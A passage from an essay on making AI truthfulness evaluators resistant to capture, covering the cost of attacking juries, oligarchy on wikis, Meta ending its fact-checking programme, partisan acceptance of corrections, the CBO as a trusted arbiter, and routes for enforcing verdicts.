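| $1,000 deposit, returned after a week to those who vote with the majority | $201,000 tied up, but about $200 in lost interest | Excludes poorer judges and rewards conformity |
| Reputation, earned by eight hours of useful work at $15 an hour | $24,000 | Keeps out newcomers |
| Random selection of 1,000 judges from 100,000 members with phone codes | $2,000 | Those selected may know little or decline |

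The deposit may be one of the weakest barriers, though it looks like the strongest, because a successful attacker gets the money back. It mainly excludes attackers who can't raise $201,000 and favors the rich, much as token voting does. Reputation costs more to fake, but an attacker can reuse the same accounts, which lowers the cost to $2,400 per verdict over ten verdicts. If members earn reputation by agreeing with past verdicts, honest members also learn to conform.

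Random selection forces an attacker to infiltrate the whole membership. The attacker needs about 20,000 accounts in the pool of 100,000 to expect a majority among the 1,000 people drawn. At $120 of work per account, that would cost $2.4 million, so random selection and reputation are much stronger together than either is alone. The organisers would have to keep the names of those selected secret until they had voted, since otherwise the attacker could bribe about 100 of them instead of infiltrating the pool.

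### Capture by insiders

None of these controls stops the people who already run the mechanism. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that democratic organisations tend to fall under the control of a few leaders as they grow, and that the leaders' interests drift away from the members'. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested for oligarchy on wikis hosted by the company Wikia, many of them about games, films and television. From 76,473 wikis, they took the 1% with the most contributors and removed those with faulty data. That left 683 wikis, with a record of every edit up to April 2010. They looked for three signs of oligarchy, adjusting for each wiki's age and level of activity.

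1. As the number of contributors grew, wikis became less likely to appoint administrators. Whenever contributors multiplied by about 2.7, the odds of adding an administrator in a given week fell to 0.81 times their earlier level.
2. Administrators did more of the editing on the pages where members discuss policy.
3. Administrators undid more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill left out newcomers and people whose edits others often undid, so that routine removal of vandalism would not inflate the count.

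The second and third effects were small. According to the paper's table of coefficients, doubling the number of contributors was associated with roughly 2% more policy editing by administrators and 3% more reversals of experienced contributors' work. The text reports effects of 3% and 5% for a 1% rise in contributors, which the table doesn't support. Shaw and Hill say that an extra reversal every several weeks might not feel like a stark shift into oligarchy.

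The study doesn't show that the administrators were wrong. A growing wiki may not need many more administrators, and some of the edits they undid were probably bad. Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) examined how Wikipedia's policy on verifiability developed and found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy there. It covers one policy on one unusually large site, so its findings are compatible with a different average across hundreds of smaller wikis.

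Still, a faction inside a wiki could avoid most of the work of capturing it by recruiting administrators. The median wiki in the sample had 218 contributors, and the median number of administrators was seven. On a wiki with those numbers, a faction could try to recruit dozens of contributors or just four of the seven administrators. The same shortcut exists wherever a few people write the scoring code, hold most of the tokens or choose the AI models on a panel.

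Fixed terms, votes to remove office-holders and random assignment of cases would make each office less valuable to someone trying to take over the mechanism. The right to leave with a copy of the work also helps. In 2002 many contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia, worried that the site might carry advertising, copied its articles to a new encyclopedia that they ran. The threat of leaving is weaker when the owner controls something nobody can copy, such as X's audience.

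### Meta stops paying the fact-checkers

An evaluator can stay independent and still lose nearly all its influence. Meta started paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016. When they rated a Facebook post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the programme would end in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. In April Meta replaced them with notes that users write and rate, as on X. Unlike a fact-checker's false rating, a note doesn't reduce a post's reach.

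One company's decision was enough to weaken the fact-checkers, without anyone capturing them or refuting their verdicts. Donald Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when reporters asked whether the change was a response to his threats, he said, "Probably." That is only his guess, but the arrangement did allow a politician to weaken many fact-checkers by pressuring a single customer.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta had relaxed other content rules at the same time, and these figures don't count falsehoods, so they are weak evidence about the effects of losing fact-checking.

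In September 2025 Meta said that more than 70,000 contributors to the replacement had written 15,000 notes and that 6% had been published, or about 900. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, proposed 65 notes over four months, and three appeared. Meta reported that over 68 million pieces of content viewed in the European Union in the second half of 2023 had carried fact-checking labels. The totals aren't directly comparable, because software copied each fact-check onto many similar posts. But that copying gave professional fact-checks much of their reach, and the notes had nothing close to it at the start.

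These numbers don't measure whether Americans now believe more falsehoods. Meta kept the programme in other countries at first, so researchers could compare how the same false claims spread in the United States and, say, Canada before and after April 2025.

### Do people accept verdicts against their side?

Zuckerberg's complaint matched what many Americans already thought. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said fact-checkers tend to favour one side.

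Experimental results are more hopeful. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 American participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% on average, and still by about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

People can also accept a correction without changing whom they support. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed participants corrections of claims Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. This is encouraging for a truthfulness standard, which only has to correct the belief.

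But unlike viewers and users, participants in an experiment can't easily walk away. A month after Fox News called the 2020 election for Joe Biden, its smaller rival Newsmax, which had been more sympathetic to Trump's claims of fraud, beat it in the ratings for an hour one evening among viewers aged 25 to 54. A chatbot user who dislikes certified answers can switch just as easily. Researchers could measure this by giving partisans an AI assistant that occasionally contradicts their side, then offering them a more agreeable one and counting how many switch.

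### Agreeing on a method before seeing its answers

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden suggests seeking early agreement on how far to trust AI-based methods. On many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side future methods will support. Behind this "veil of ignorance", both sides might agree to give a method significant weight. Once its answers are known, the side that dislikes them has a reason to call the method unreliable.

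Good evidence supports the last step. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. Participants thought a study was better conducted when its result agreed with their view, even though the researchers varied which method went with which result. But the experiment didn't test whether people who approve a method in advance stick with it after seeing the result.

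Finnveden's example of a lasting agreement is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress set up in the 1970s to provide non-partisan estimates. In a survey Finnveden cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. Politicians of both parties have attacked estimates they disliked, yet the office has survived for half a century.

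The CBO faced a harder test in 2025, when it estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republican senators chose to measure the bill against a baseline that treated expiring tax cuts as permanent, and the CBO's figures on that baseline showed a reduction of about $0.5 trillion. The senators changed the result without replacing the CBO, so an agreement on a truth evaluator would also have to specify how it words the claims, which evidence it considers and who may change those rules.

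People also already have expectations about which way existing chatbots lean. Trump assumed in his order on "woke AI" that they leaned left, so his supporters would probably expect the same of a method based on them. People may still be able to agree on methods for settling questions that nobody has asked yet, such as which statements in a random sample of next year's AI output are false. Researchers could test this on a small scale by asking half of a group of partisans to rate a method before it gives a verdict and the other half afterwards, then comparing how many in each half accept a verdict against their side.

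### Making the verdicts count

Evans and colleagues describe enforcement by industry, by law or by something in between. Any such enforcement would make developers follow the evaluator even if it had been captured.

| Route | Who must comply | What a captor gains | How users can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Every developer that operates in the country | A say in almost every system's answers | Foreign or illegal systems |
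| Procurement | Companies that sell to the government | Influence over the AI that officials use | Versions sold to other customers |
| App stores | Developers that distribute through them | The power to remove a system from most phones | A web browser |
| Public demand | Developers that want a certificate | The certificate's reputation | Any uncertified system |

The routes can also combine. In August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. Because one company controlled access to every iPhone in the country, the government didn't have to pursue each developer. If an app store required certificates of truthfulness, anyone who could pressure its owner would have the same shortcut.

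Relying on public demand gives the least power to anyone who captures an evaluator, but it also does the least to restrain a developer whose customers enjoy being misled. A reasonable middle course is a law that requires developers to hand over records and display an evaluator's verdict beside the disputed answer, but doesn't require them to change the answer. Users would see verdicts they hadn't asked for, and a captured evaluator could cast doubt on a true answer but couldn't force the developer to change it.

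A verdict's force should also depend on how much it would cost to buy. If buying a jury's verdict costs $2.4 million, the jury can safely decide whether the hat company pays a $100,000 fine. But it shouldn't decide whether the most popular chatbot stays available in the month before an election, because a party or a foreign government might be willing to pay that much for the verdict.
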